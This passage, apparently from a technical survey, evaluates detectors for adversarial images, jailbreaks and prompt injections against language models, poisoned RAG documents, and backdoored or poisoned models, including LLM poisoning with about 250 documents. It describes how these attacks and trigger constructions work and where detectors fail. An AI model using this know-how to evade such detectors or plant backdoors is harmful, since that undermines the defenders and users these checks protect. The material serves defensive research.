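| FGSM | Average | 97.58% / 0.9865 | 93.15% / 0.9915 | 92.43% / 0.9941 |
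| PGD | Carlini–Wagner | 98.00% / 0.9868 | 95.75% / 0.9936 | 91.60% / 0.9980 |
| PGD | DAmageNet | 97.00% / 0.9839 | 90.43% / 0.9963 | 91.88% / 0.9970 |
| PGD | All four mixed | 96.31% / 0.9840 | 97.60% / 0.9910 | 96.20% / 0.9980 |
| PGD | Average | 97.29% / 0.9836 | 95.18% / 0.9924 | 94.72% / 0.9955 |
| Carlini–Wagner | PGD | 98.35% / 0.9871 | 99.30% / 0.9989 | 99.35% / 0.9990 |
| Carlini–Wagner | DAmageNet | 88.79% / 0.9797 | 86.17% / 0.9919 | 89.84% / 0.9925 |
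| Carlini–Wagner | All four mixed | 94.41% / 0.9850 | 93.91% / 0.9964 | 95.60% / 0.9980 |
| Carlini–Wagner | Average | 94.95% / 0.9839 | 94.60% / 0.9963 | 95.49% / 0.9970 |
| DAmageNet | Average | 97.91% / 0.9868 | 93.77% / 0.9899 | 98.08% / 0.9988 |

The averages include the mixed test, which contains the training attack, so they are not pure held-out-family results.

The paper names XGBoost as the best detector overall, with an average accuracy of 95.22%. But the mean of the SVM's four averages in the table is higher, at 96.9%. XGBoost has a higher AUC, so it ranks images better, while the SVM makes fewer errors at the threshold it learned in training.

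The neural network trained on Carlini–Wagner and tested on DAmageNet had an accuracy of only 86.17%, but its AUC was above 0.99, meaning that it scored a random attacked image higher than a random clean one more than 99% of the time. The likely cause of this gap is a misplaced threshold. If, for example, clean images score around 0.1, familiar attacks around 0.9 and unfamiliar attacks around 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 misses the unfamiliar attacks, but the AUC stays high because they still score higher than the clean images.

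If all of that network's errors were missed attacks, it missed about 28% of the attacks. A better threshold would catch many of those it missed. If the scores of both classes followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.9919 would allow an accuracy of about 95.5%. But the defender can't find the best threshold for a new attack without examples of it.

The paper states that DAmageNet was used only for testing, yet it reports results for detectors trained on DAmageNet. This makes it harder to tell which attacks were new to the detectors.

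The other problem is visual jailbreaks, which are images altered so that a model that takes both pictures and text will answer harmful requests. Yang and colleagues present these as a new attack. Detection accuracy was 86.82% when no pixel value could change by more than 16/255 of the brightness range, and 98.20% with no limit. They don't name the classifier they used. They say they split the jailbreak images 8:2 into training and test sets, but then call the detector "pre-trained". If it was trained on the 80%, this was a matched test.

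### Earlier detectors

*SafetyNet* (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017) trains a radial SVM on activations from the target model's later layers. It first converts activations above a threshold to 1 and the rest to 0, which turns each image into a string of bits. The SVM then compares an image's string with those of the training images.

In matched tests on CIFAR-10, the SVM did about as well as a neural network that used the original activations. DeepFool was the hardest attack to detect, especially on ImageNet, where there were 1,000 possible wrong labels. It became much easier to detect when Lu and colleagues modified it to push the right label out of the model's top five, which takes a larger change.

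SafetyNet was also tested on a model that judges whether a photograph and its depth map show a real scene. An SVM using one layer flagged 88.6% of attacked fakes and 81.0% of attacked real scenes. But it also flagged 17.1% of unattacked fakes and 11.6% of unattacked real scenes, which is a lot of false alarms for a service that receives mostly unattacked images.

Lu and colleagues expected the bit strings to protect the SVM from attack as well. Rounding the activations leaves almost no gradient, so an attacker can't easily tell which small changes would lower the detector's score. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) warned against relying on hidden gradients for protection.

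**SpectralDefense**, by Harder and colleagues, compared image and model features on CIFAR-10, training a separate logistic regression for each attack. One version used the magnitudes in the image's Fourier spectrum. The other applied the Fourier transform to the target model's activations and used the phases. Half the test images were clean, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Attack | Image spectrum | Activation spectrum |
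|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98.1% | 97.0% |
| BIM | 93.5% | 98.0% |
| PGD | 93.6% | 96.9% |
| DeepFool | 58.0% | 86.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 54.7% | 86.8% |

The image spectrum was enough to detect FGSM, BIM and PGD, but was of little use against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. In a 2022 retest on another target model, the image-spectrum detector again did poorly on Carlini–Wagner, with an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.97 for the version that used activations.

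**multiLID.** That retest comes from Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper (2022), in *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection*. Their own detector, multiLID, is a random forest that extends Ma and colleagues' neighbour measure, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). For an input whose *k* nearest clean neighbours lie at distances *d₁* to *dₖ* at some layer of the target model,

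$$\text{LID} = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{d_i}{d_k}\right)^{-1}$$

LID produces one number per layer, which can hide useful differences. Say *k* is 4 and the values of −log(*dᵢ*/*dₖ*) are 1.0, 0.4, 0.1 and 0 for one image, and 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0 for another. Both sets add up to 1.5, so both images have a LID of 2.67, even though the first image's nearest neighbour is much closer relative to its fourth. multiLID keeps the values separate, so 20 neighbours at each of 13 layers give 260 features per image.

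In matched tests on six attacks, including AutoAttack, the random forest made no errors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) or ImageNet. Most of the improvement came from the features. On Carlini–Wagner images from ImageNet, logistic regression with the original LID values had an F1 score of 59.0%. (F1 combines the share of attacks flagged with the share of alarms that are correct.) With the separate values, it reached 99.1%, so the forest could add less than one percentage point.

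Lorenz and colleagues trained and tested on one attack at a time, at a fixed strength, so they do not claim to have solved the problem. When they tested on a different attack from the one used in training, the threshold problem was even worse than in FeatureLens. A forest trained on DeepFool and tested on BIM, both on CIFAR-10, had an AUC of 1.00 but an accuracy of 53.6%. It ranked the images perfectly but classified them little better than chance. A forest trained on DeepFool and tested on AutoAttack, using ImageNet, had an average AUC of 0.28, so it tended to give clean images the higher scores, which moving the threshold can't fix.

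*Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2023) later used the same features to recognise AI-generated pictures. The features therefore respond to more than attacks, so a service whose users upload generated pictures should include some of these pictures in its benign training examples.

### Why small L2 changes are harder to detect

Attacks that change most of the image by a noticeable amount leave the traces that are easiest to recognise. FGSM does this, and so can BIM and PGD under an L-infinity limit. The thousands of small changes together clearly shift the image's spectrum.

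That shift gets smaller as the allowed perturbation shrinks. Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, trained random forests on image spectra at five attack strengths. The table shows the forest's F1 score and how often the attack fooled the target model.

| Largest change to any value | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: F1 | ImageNet: attack success | ImageNet: F1 |
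|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 98.2% | 100% | 87.1% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 93.8% | 100% | 77.4% |
| 2/255 | 93.1% | 85.0% | 100% | 60.2% |
| 1/255 | 49.6% | 70.8% | 99.9% | 53.4% |
| 0.5/255 | 12.3% | 54.8% | 96.9% | 54.4% |

If half the test images are attacks, flagging every image gives an F1 of 66.7%, so a detector that scores lower is of little use. On CIFAR-10, the smallest changes are harder to detect but usually fail to fool the model. On ImageNet, a change of 1/255 fooled the model almost every time, and Lorenz and colleagues leave the reason open.

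On ImageNet at 8/255, the forest caught 99.3% of attacks, which the paper reports as its detection accuracy. But with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, an F1 of 87.1% implies that the forest also flagged about 29% of the clean ones.

An L2 limit can force the change to be this small. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74. An L2 limit of 0.25 is about a seventh of that. An attack that spread this distance evenly would move each value by about 1.2/255, barely more than one step on the 256-level scale of ordinary image files.

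Such a small change can still fool the target model. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review that retested eight detectors, used PGD with this limit to cut a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 89.1% to 14.0%. One detector was an SVM that used 18 image statistics and was trained on PGD images. It caught 99.9% of FGSM images with changes of 16/255, and 93.2% of PGD images with an L-infinity limit of the same size. It caught only 7.4% of the L2 images, hardly more than the 6.6% of clean images it flagged by mistake.

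Part of that failure may come from the training set, which seems to have contained only L-infinity versions of PGD. But in the same review, a logistic regression that used LID and was trained on the L2 attack itself still caught only 30.5% of the images, with a false-positive rate of 16.8%.

DeepFool and the L2 version of Carlini–Wagner search for the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel an image. AutoAttack includes a similar method, FAB. When Lorenz and colleagues ran AutoAttack's four attacks separately on CIFAR-10, logistic regression on the image spectrum had an F1 of 94% on one of the two PGD variants and 60% on FAB. AutoAttack normally starts with PGD and runs each later attack only on images that are still classified correctly. A detector's good score on AutoAttack as a whole may therefore mostly reflect how well it detects PGD.

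Model features help because even a tiny adversarial change has to alter the model's answer, so its effect must show up somewhere inside the model. Harder and colleagues observed this layer by layer with a detector that used the magnitudes of the activation spectrum. Its AUC for DeepFool rose from 0.62 at the first layers to 0.95 at the last, while for BIM it was already 0.975 at the first layers.

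Small changes are harder to detect, even in matched tests. DeepFool stops altering an image as soon as the model's label changes, so the activations can stay close to those of a clean image that is hard to classify. In these tests, Craighero and colleagues' combined detector always had an AUC of at least 0.98 on FGSM and BIM, but between 0.83 and 0.96 on DeepFool.

FeatureLens doesn't fit this pattern. Its XGBoost classifier correctly classified 99.7% of Carlini–Wagner and clean images without access to the target model, while Harder and colleagues' logistic regression, using the image spectrum, was close to guessing. FeatureLens's richer features may explain the difference, or its Carlini–Wagner images may contain larger changes. The attacked images may also have been resized or saved differently from the clean ones, leaving a trace unrelated to the attack. That would help explain why accuracy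 was almost the same for all four attacks. It could be tested by running clean images through every step of the attack software except the attack itself and seeing whether the detector flags them.

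## Detecting malicious prompts to language models

A malicious prompt is an adversarial input written as text to make a large language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, do something its developer or user doesn't want. In a jailbreak, the attacker tries to get around the model's safety training so that it answers a request it would normally refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker tries to replace the instructions the model is supposed to follow. The injection is indirect if the attacker puts it in something the model reads while working for someone else, such as an email. Prompt datasets often also include plain harmful requests and attempts to extract secrets.

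An image attack starts from a clean image, so defenders can train a classifier on clean and attacked versions of the same picture. A malicious prompt usually has no clean original, so defenders tend to collect attacks from some sources and harmless prompts from others. The two groups then differ in topic, length and style as well as intent, and a classifier can learn to separate them by any of these differences.

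### Turning a prompt into features

The simplest features are short strings of characters. In *The Mirror Design Pattern*, Corll (2026) recorded which strings of three to five characters occur in each prompt and trained a linear SVM to give each string a weight.

An embedding captures more of a text's meaning. An embedding model converts a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each number becomes a feature for a random forest, an SVM or boosted trees.

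The defender can also use a language model's activations, either from the target model or from a smaller model running beside it. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran each prompt through Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B and took the 4,096 activations of its last layer at the end of the user's message. A logistic regression then used these activations to estimate the probability that the prompt was malicious. Researchers call this kind of simple classifier a linear probe.

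Goren, Katz and Wolf (2025), in *AlignTree*, combined SVMs and a random forest. They first looked for a "refusal direction" in the model's activations. The candidates were differences between two averages,

$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

taken at different layers and positions in the prompt. They kept the candidate that most affected the model's refusals when they added it to the activations or removed it. The projection *h*·*r*/‖*r*‖ then measures how far a prompt's activations point in that direction, and each layer supplies one such number. Next, they trained a radial SVM at each of eight positions in every layer, kept the most accurate ones, and converted their scores to probabilities with Platt scaling. A random forest of 50 trees made the final decision. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the forest receives 32 projections and 16 SVM probabilities.

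### An early study with embeddings

In *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, Ayub and Majumdar (2024) collected 467,057 different prompts from six public datasets. About 23.5% of the prompts were malicious. The researchers computed embeddings with three models and split the prompts at random, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. The three classifiers they tested all did best with OpenAI's embeddings, which each contain 1,536 numbers.

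| Classifier | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.764 | 0.867 | 0.870 |
| XGBoost | 0.726 | 0.832 | 0.841 |
| Logistic regression | 0.637 | 0.793 | 0.807 |

Precision and recall here both seem to be averages over the malicious and harmless classes, weighted by class size, whereas precision normally means the share of alarms that are correct. If the AUC was calculated from yes-or-no predictions, the random forest's precision, recall and AUC would all fit a model that caught only 56% of attacks and flagged about 4% of harmless prompts. On the same assumption, XGBoost caught about 51% of attacks.

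The study's comparison with released detectors needs similar caution. It lists an AUC of 0.500 and a precision of 0.762 for one of them. A detector that can't separate the classes would have a precision of about 0.24 on attacks, because about 24% of the prompts are malicious. The 0.762 figure is probably the precision on harmless prompts.

### When a whole dataset is new

A random split puts prompts from every dataset in both the training set and the test set. Fomin also ran a harder test with 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, training on 17 of them, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset. This is a held-out-family test in which a family is all the prompts from one dataset.

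In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained SVMs on the activations of seven language models, using one set of harmful requests and one set of harmless instructions, and tested them on two other sets of harmful requests. In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, Galinkin and Sablotny (2024) trained a random forest on embeddings from the Snowflake model and tested it on ToxicChat, a separate dataset that includes some jailbreaks.

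| Study | Classifier and features | New prompts from the training datasets | Prompts from a dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fomin | Logistic regression, Llama-3.1-8B activations | AUC 0.996 | AUC 0.912 |
| Fomin | Logistic regression, Qwen-3.5-2B activations | AUC 0.998 | AUC 0.829 |
| Wang and colleagues | SVM, activations | Accuracy 98.8–100% | Recall 0–43% |
| Galinkin and Sablotny | Random forest, embeddings | Recall 78% | Recall 19% |

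The drop varies widely between datasets. With the Llama activations, the logistic regression's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one mixed set of attacks and harmless prompts, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. Results also depend on the language model. On InjecAgent, a set of indirect injections aimed at AI agents, the probe caught 98.9% of attacks with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B.

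Training on more datasets probably helps. Wang and colleagues' SVMs caught at most 43% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, while Fomin's logistic regression caught 91% after training on many other datasets. But Fomin's model caught only 43% of the requests in HarmBench, a similar set.

Galinkin and Sablotny's forest did much better on a third test set, JailbreakHub, where it caught 96% of jailbreaks. But a single research group had collected both JailbreakHub and most of the training prompts, so this result is weak evidence of how well the forest would detect jailbreaks from new sources.

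Fomin also left whole types of attack out of training. When both sets of plain harmful requests were left out, the logistic regression's accuracy on them was 44.6%, compared with 71.1% when only one set was left out at a time. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, leaving out the whole type lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point more than leaving out one dataset at a time. Within these two types, the classifier had evidently learned little from the other datasets that helped it on the one left out.

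AlignTree's random forest was also less effective against an unfamiliar attack. With a small Qwen model as the target, it cut the success rate of two attack families in its training data from 51% to 6% and from 48% to 0%. For PromptInject, a set of injections absent from training, it cut the rate only from 50% to 41%. It stopped most requests for malicious code, another set absent from training, reducing their success rate from 91% to 4%, but these are direct harmful requests and probably resemble those used to train the SVMs. Success rates also depend on which prompts the target model refuses by itself, so they do not directly measure the detector's recall.

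A matched test can make very different methods look equally good. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) classified prompts by their distance from typical harmful and harmless examples, using a specially trained embedding model. On two benchmarks, this method was 0.3 percentage points less accurate than a trained classifier. When Fomin tested a similar distance method on whole datasets left out of training, it was 5.8 points less accurate than logistic regression, and more than 30 points worse on two sets of indirect injections.

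David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, improved results on new datasets with a change to the features that requires little extra compute. They added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the language model to classify the message as malicious or benign. They took the activations at the end of that instruction, then discarded the instruction so that it didn't affect the model's answer. With Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the logistic regression's average AUC on left-out datasets from 0.898 to 0.936, and its average recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 31% to 51%.

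Even with this change, a classifier with a good AUC could miss most attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. With a Qwen model, the logistic regression had an AUC of 0.902 on a set of password-extraction attempts but caught only 0.5% of them at that rate.

### Learning the dataset instead of the attack

In Fomin's collection, six datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A classifier that recognises the formatting of a harmless email archive can therefore label everything in it correctly without learning anything about attacks. Such a feature, called a shortcut, works on a random train-test split because the test prompts share the same formatting, but it can fail on prompts from a new source.

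Fomin trained another logistic regression on the activations to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 89% of the time. Removing the activation patterns that best identified the datasets lowered overall accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 percentage points, with a gain of 21 points on one set of indirect injections and a loss of 34 on another. Some of these patterns seem to help identify attacks as well. Fomin tried seven changes in all, and the best improved accuracy by only 0.7 points.

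It is less certain how much of the drop is due to shortcuts. Disabling the 14 most obvious shortcut features that Fomin found changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, perhaps because other features carried the same information.

Wang and colleagues tested the role of style more directly by having a language model replace the harmful words in requests while keeping the sentence structure. A question about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. Their SVMs still flagged 63–92% of these harmless sentences as harmful. When the researchers had the sentences reworded in a different style, the SVMs correctly classified 83–100% of them as harmless. Much of what the SVMs had learned was therefore the phrasing of requests in the harmful datasets.

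Naive Bayes, a much simpler classifier, could find similar patterns by adding up evidence from individual words or short word sequences. It was more than 95% accurate on most of the matched tests. A high score from a classifier that uses activations therefore does not prove that it has learned what makes a request harmful.

Corll tried to remove the shortcuts from the training data. The method, called Mirror, sorts attacks by type and language and matches each group with harmless prompts of similar topic, format and length. As with adding noise to clean images, the aim is for the two classes to differ only in what the detector needs to learn. In an early version, a linear SVM had an F1 of 0.788 when trained on unmatched data and 0.837 on matched data. Corll also found that 18.6% of the test examples had leaked into the unmatched training data, which would have inflated the unmatched version's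 score without a check for copies.

A large dataset can still cover few types of attack. The attacks in *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers* (2025) all came from one competition, and the researchers estimated that these attacks were of only eight types.

### Comparison with language-model classifiers

Many developers use a small language model already fine-tuned to recognise malicious prompts. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is designed to detect jailbreaks and injections, and its Llama Guard 3 is designed to detect harmful content. Developers can also ask a general language model to judge each prompt.

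Fomin compared these with the logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B activations, and always tested the regression on datasets it had not trained on. The judge was also Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each detector flagged.

| Detector | Harmless prompts | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Secret extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4 | 36.7 | 48.5 | 37.3 | 100.0 |
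| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0 | 97.4 | 28.9 | 27.4 | 15.2 |
| Llama as judge | 4.4 | 85.8 | 60.0 | 7.1 | 31.8 |
| Logistic regression, threshold 0.5 | 6.8 | 69.7 | 71.2 | 66.7 | 79.2 |
| Logistic regression, threshold 0.9 | 3.7 | 64.7 | 59.5 | 53.1 | 68.7 |

No detector was best at everything. Llama Guard 3 caught almost all the harmful requests, which Meta built it to detect. The logistic regression caught more indirect injections than any other detector. Prompt Guard 2 missed many attacks, but it also flagged far fewer harmless prompts, so part of the difference comes from its stricter threshold.

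Two other fine-tuned models, both versions of the small language model DeBERTa, show how much the threshold matters. ProtectAI's model flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts but only 8% of indirect injections. The model from deepset caught more than 99.9% of indirect injections but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts, which makes it unusable for most services.

The judge's results depended heavily on its instructions. With three worked examples, it caught 46% of indirect injections at a false-positive rate of 3.5%, while the logistic regression caught 68% at almost the same false-positive rate. The judge was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and a current frontier model would probably do better. Even small models can do well on plain harmful requests. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them directly, the models classified at least 96.5% of the prompts in each dataset correctly.

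Simple classifiers have a clearer advantage in speed. Corll ran the character-string SVM and the smallest version of Prompt Guard 2 on the same machine and the same 524 prompts.

| Measure | Linear SVM | Prompt Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 96.0% | 44.4% |
| False-positive rate | 11.2% | 5.1% |
| Median delay | 0.13 ms | 49 ms |
| Delay exceeded by 5% of prompts | 1.4 ms | 324 ms |

The accuracy comparison favours the SVM, because Corll trained it on data of the same kind as the test prompts and used Prompt Guard 2 as released. This difference in training doesn't explain the difference in delay. Small neural networks can also be about as slow as Prompt Guard 2. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) built a detector from three such networks, and it takes about 50 ms on an ordinary processor.

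An embedding classifier is slower than its random forest alone because the embedding model has to process the prompt first. If another company runs that model, the defender also has to pay for each call and send users' prompts to that company.

An activation probe adds very little computation when it uses the target model's own activations. David and Fomin cite an estimate that such probes need about a millionth of the computation that a separate language-model monitor does. A company that rents a closed model would have to run an open one alongside it to get activations for the probe, which adds back much of the computation saved.

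### Harmless prompts that mention attacks

People also write about attacks for legitimate reasons. For example, a security analyst may ask a chatbot to summarise a report that quotes a jailbreak. The quotation contains the same words as a jailbreak used in an attack, but the analyst doesn't want the model to follow it.

Corll tested a linear SVM and Prompt Guard 2 on security documents that quote or discuss attacks. The SVM wrongly flagged 51.9% of them, compared with 21.3% for Prompt Guard 2. Raising the SVM's threshold reduced its false positive rate on these documents to 12.3%, but a higher threshold also lets more attacks through.

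Using activations doesn't necessarily prevent these false alarms. Wang and colleagues' SVMs flagged 40–80% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions in the XSTest dataset, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Language models used as judges can also raise false alarms. When Fomin prompted Llama-3.1-8B to act as a security analyst, it caught 93% of indirect injections but also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset.

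An ordinary benign test set may contain few prompts like these, so the defender should measure the false-positive rate on them separately. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) does this with NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections. Harmless prompts that resemble attacks also belong in the training data. Neves and colleagues included harmless role-play, short commands and requests for structured output among their benign examples because attacks often take the same forms.

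Another approach is to screen every prompt with a fast SVM and send the ones it flags to a slower model that considers the context. Blocking a prompt only when both models flag it reduces false alarms, but an attack gets through if either model misses it. With Prompt Guard 2 as the second model, the pair could have caught at most 44.4% of the attacks in Corll's test, while the SVM alone caught 96.0%.

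## Detecting poisoned training data and backdoored models

Defenders can look for poisoning in the training samples, in the finished model or, when several parties train a model together, in the updates each party sends. A classifier that checks training samples may have to find a few hundred poisoned samples among millions. For a classifier that checks finished models, each labelled example is a trained model, so even a few thousand examples take hours to produce.

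### Triggers in image spectra

A trigger that people overlook can stand out in an image's frequency spectrum. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so low frequencies dominate. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, examined eight published triggers and found that all added strong high frequencies. A pasted square adds them through its sharp edges. Blending in a faint second picture adds them because the two pictures are unrelated, so neighbouring pixels differ more.

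They trained a neural network to recognise these traces without using any of the eight triggers. The benign class was ordinary images, and the attack class was images they had altered by adding a white rectangle, a coloured rectangle, random noise, a shadow or a faint copy of another image. The network received only each image's spectrum.

The detector flagged an average of 98.5% of the images that contained triggers. The lowest rate was 90.5%, for a white square like the one in *BadNets* on CIFAR-10 pictures. Half the test images were clean, so the reported accuracy implies a false-positive rate of about 2% on CIFAR-10 and 12% on traffic signs. A network that used pixels instead of the spectrum detected only 1.4% of the white squares on CIFAR-10.

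These triggers were new to the detector, but the test was easier than a true held-out-family test. Zeng and colleagues had chosen the five alterations because they resemble the ways attackers make triggers.

Changing the dataset hurt the detector's performance more than changing the trigger. The detector trained on CIFAR-10 still caught at least 96% of the traffic signs altered with each trigger, but its accuracy of about 68% means that it also flagged roughly 63% of the clean signs. Zeng and colleagues then trained it further on 100 clean signs and 100 altered ones. This lowered the false-positive rate to about 17%, but it also reduced the share of blended pictures the detector caught from 96% to 46%.

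The detector's main weakness is smooth triggers, which lack the high frequencies it detects. Zeng and colleagues made one by repeatedly adjusting a pattern to push images towards one label and filtering out the high frequencies after each adjustment. The backdoor worked on 97% of images and lowered the model's accuracy on clean ones by only about one percentage point.

How well the detector generalised to other smooth triggers depended on which one was added to its training set. After training on one crudely smoothed pattern, it recognised that pattern with 95.7% accuracy but missed other smoothed patterns and the optimised trigger. When trained on the optimised trigger instead, it recognised that trigger with 82.5% accuracy and caught 89.4% of images with other smoothed patterns. The optimised trigger was the hardest to tell from clean images, so a decision boundary that classified it as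 an attack also classified most of the others as attacks. Zeng and colleagues compare such examples to the support vectors of an SVM.

### Poisoned documents in a retrieval database

Many chatbots look up documents and add them to the prompt before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An attacker who gets false texts into the database can change the answers without modifying the model, such as by making the chatbot name Mount Fuji as the world's highest mountain. These texts are not training data, but the defender again has to find a few planted items among many genuine ones.

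In *RevPRAG*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) built a detector that classifies answers instead of documents. They planted texts using three published attacks and recorded the language model's activations in every layer at the end of the prompt. They labelled the activations "correct" if the model retrieved accurate texts and answered correctly, and "poisoned" if it retrieved planted texts and gave the attacker's answer.

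A neural network then turned each set of activations into a point in a smaller space. It trained on groups of three: an example *a*, another example *p* from the same class, and an example *n* from the other class. The loss for each group was

$$L=\max\bigl(d(a,p)-d(a,n)+\text{margin},\;0\bigr)$$

where *d* is the distance between two points. The loss reaches zero once *a* is closer to its own class than to the other by at least the margin. To judge a new answer, the detector finds the nearest of 100 labelled examples and copies its label.

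In tests with five language models, the network caught 96–99.9% of poisoned answers and flagged 0.1–7.5% of correct ones. It did about as well when only one of the five retrieved texts was planted. The three attacks were about equally hard to detect, but the main results don't include a test on an attack left out of training. Tan and colleagues suggest collecting new examples and retraining when new attacks appear.

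The labels also leave out ordinary mistakes, such as wrong answers based on a genuine document that is out of date. The network may therefore have partly learned to recognise wrong answers, whatever their cause. Consistent with this explanation, Tan and colleagues applied a detector designed to find factual errors that models make by themselves to the same task, and it caught about 94% of the poisoned answers.

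Defenders without access to activations can check the retrieved texts instead. In the same comparison, a text classifier based on the small language model RoBERTa caught 95–98% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 2–7%. RevPRAG caught 97–99% with a false-positive rate of 1–2%.

Flagging an answer doesn't show which document to remove. The model's attention, which determines how much it draws on each part of the prompt, may help identify it. *When Context Bites* (2026) reports that attention normally spreads across the relevant documents but concentrates on the poisoned ones during an attack.

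### Label flips and clean-label poison

Label flips leave much weaker traces than triggers because they change a sample's label but not the sample itself. A spectrum detector therefore cannot detect a flipped label from the image.

Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, compared label flips with "optimal" poisoning, in which the attacker computes the samples that do the most damage. The attack moves the poison samples *X* in repeated steps:

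$$X^{(t+1)}=\Pi\left(X^{(t)}+\eta\,\frac{\partial O}{\partial X}\right)$$

Here *O* is the target model's error on a separate set of data, η is the step size, and Π brings every value back into its permitted range. Each step increases the error, but nothing keeps the samples close to real data, so they tend to end up far from it.

Paudice and colleagues filtered out training samples that lay unusually far from the others. This removed optimal poisoning samples easily and greatly reduced the damage to linear classifiers. Samples with flipped labels were much harder to detect because their features came from real data. Optimal poisoning did more damage to an unprotected classifier, but label flips did more once the filter was in place.

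The filter is an anomaly detector, but a supervised classifier has the same problem if its features describe only the sample. The classifier needs features that relate the sample to its label, such as the share of the sample's nearest neighbours with the same label. Even these features can't distinguish a maliciously flipped label from an honest labelling mistake, though a defender who only wants clean data can remove both.

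Clean-label poison is correctly labeled, so a detector must look for other clues. In Shafahi and colleagues' attack, the clearest clue is in the network's activations, where the poisoned dog image lies close to the targeted fish image. To use this clue, a detector needs activations from the network the attacker designed the poison for, or from a similar one. The altered pixels may also leave a trace in the image's frequency spectrum, but Zeng and colleagues did not test this attack.

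### How rare poisoned samples can be

About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size tested in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and were trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of a model's training data.

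Poisoned documents therefore make up a smaller share of the dataset as it grows. If documents average 1,000 tokens, 250 poisoned ones are about one in 24,000 documents in the smallest dataset and one in a million in the largest. In the largest dataset, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 2.6 million harmless documents and catch at most 250 poisoned ones.

Poisoned documents are so rare that labeled examples are also hard to collect. A defender who read 100,000 randomly chosen documents from the largest dataset would probably find no poisoned ones, so defenders have to simulate attacks to get examples.

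Checking the trained model for a backdoor avoids searching the training data for poisoned documents. The classifier labels the whole model as backdoored or clean, however few documents created the backdoor.

### Meta Neural Trojan Detection

Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) trains a meta-classifier, which takes a whole model as its input and judges whether it has a backdoor, also known as a trojan. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, designed it for people who can query a model but can't see its weights or training data. The defender needs a small clean dataset for the same task, such as recognising handwritten digits, and proceeds as follows:

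1. Train many small "shadow" models on the clean dataset. Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 clean ones, each from a different random starting point, and 2,048 with backdoors.
2. Give every shadow model the same ten inputs, called queries, and record its scores for each class. With ten classes, this produces 100 features per model.
3. Train the meta-classifier, a neural network with two layers, to predict from these features whether a model has a backdoor.
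4. Give the target model the same ten queries and pass its answers to the meta-classifier.

The queries start as random noise. During step 3, training adjusts them together with the meta-classifier so that the outputs of clean and backdoored models differ more. This works because the defender can calculate how a small change to a query would affect the meta-classifier's error. A random forest could learn from the outputs for fixed queries, but its abrupt splits don't allow the queries to be tuned gradually in this way.

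The defender doesn't know which trigger an attacker has used, so the backdoored shadow models need to cover many possibilities. Xu and colleagues generated a different trigger for each one with the formula

$$x'=(1-m)\,x+m\,\bigl((1-\alpha)\,t+\alpha x\bigr)$$

where *x* is the clean image, *t* is the trigger pattern and α is its transparency. The mask *m* is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere. If α is 0, the pattern completely replaces the pixels under the mask. If α is 0.9, a white trigger only brightens a dark pixel from 0.2 to 0.28. For each model, the defender randomly chooses the mask, pattern and transparency, the label that the trigger should produce, and the share of training data to poison. Xu and colleagues call this "jumbo learning".

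Training all the shadow models for handwritten digits took about 14 hours on one graphics card. After that, the meta-classifier could check a digit model in less than three milliseconds.

The table shows the meta-classifier's AUC on image models. The first two rows are matched tests, and the other four use triggers or methods absent from the shadow models.

| Backdoor in the target model | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
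|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.998 | 0.920 |
| Faint overlay on the whole image | 1.000 | 0.955 |
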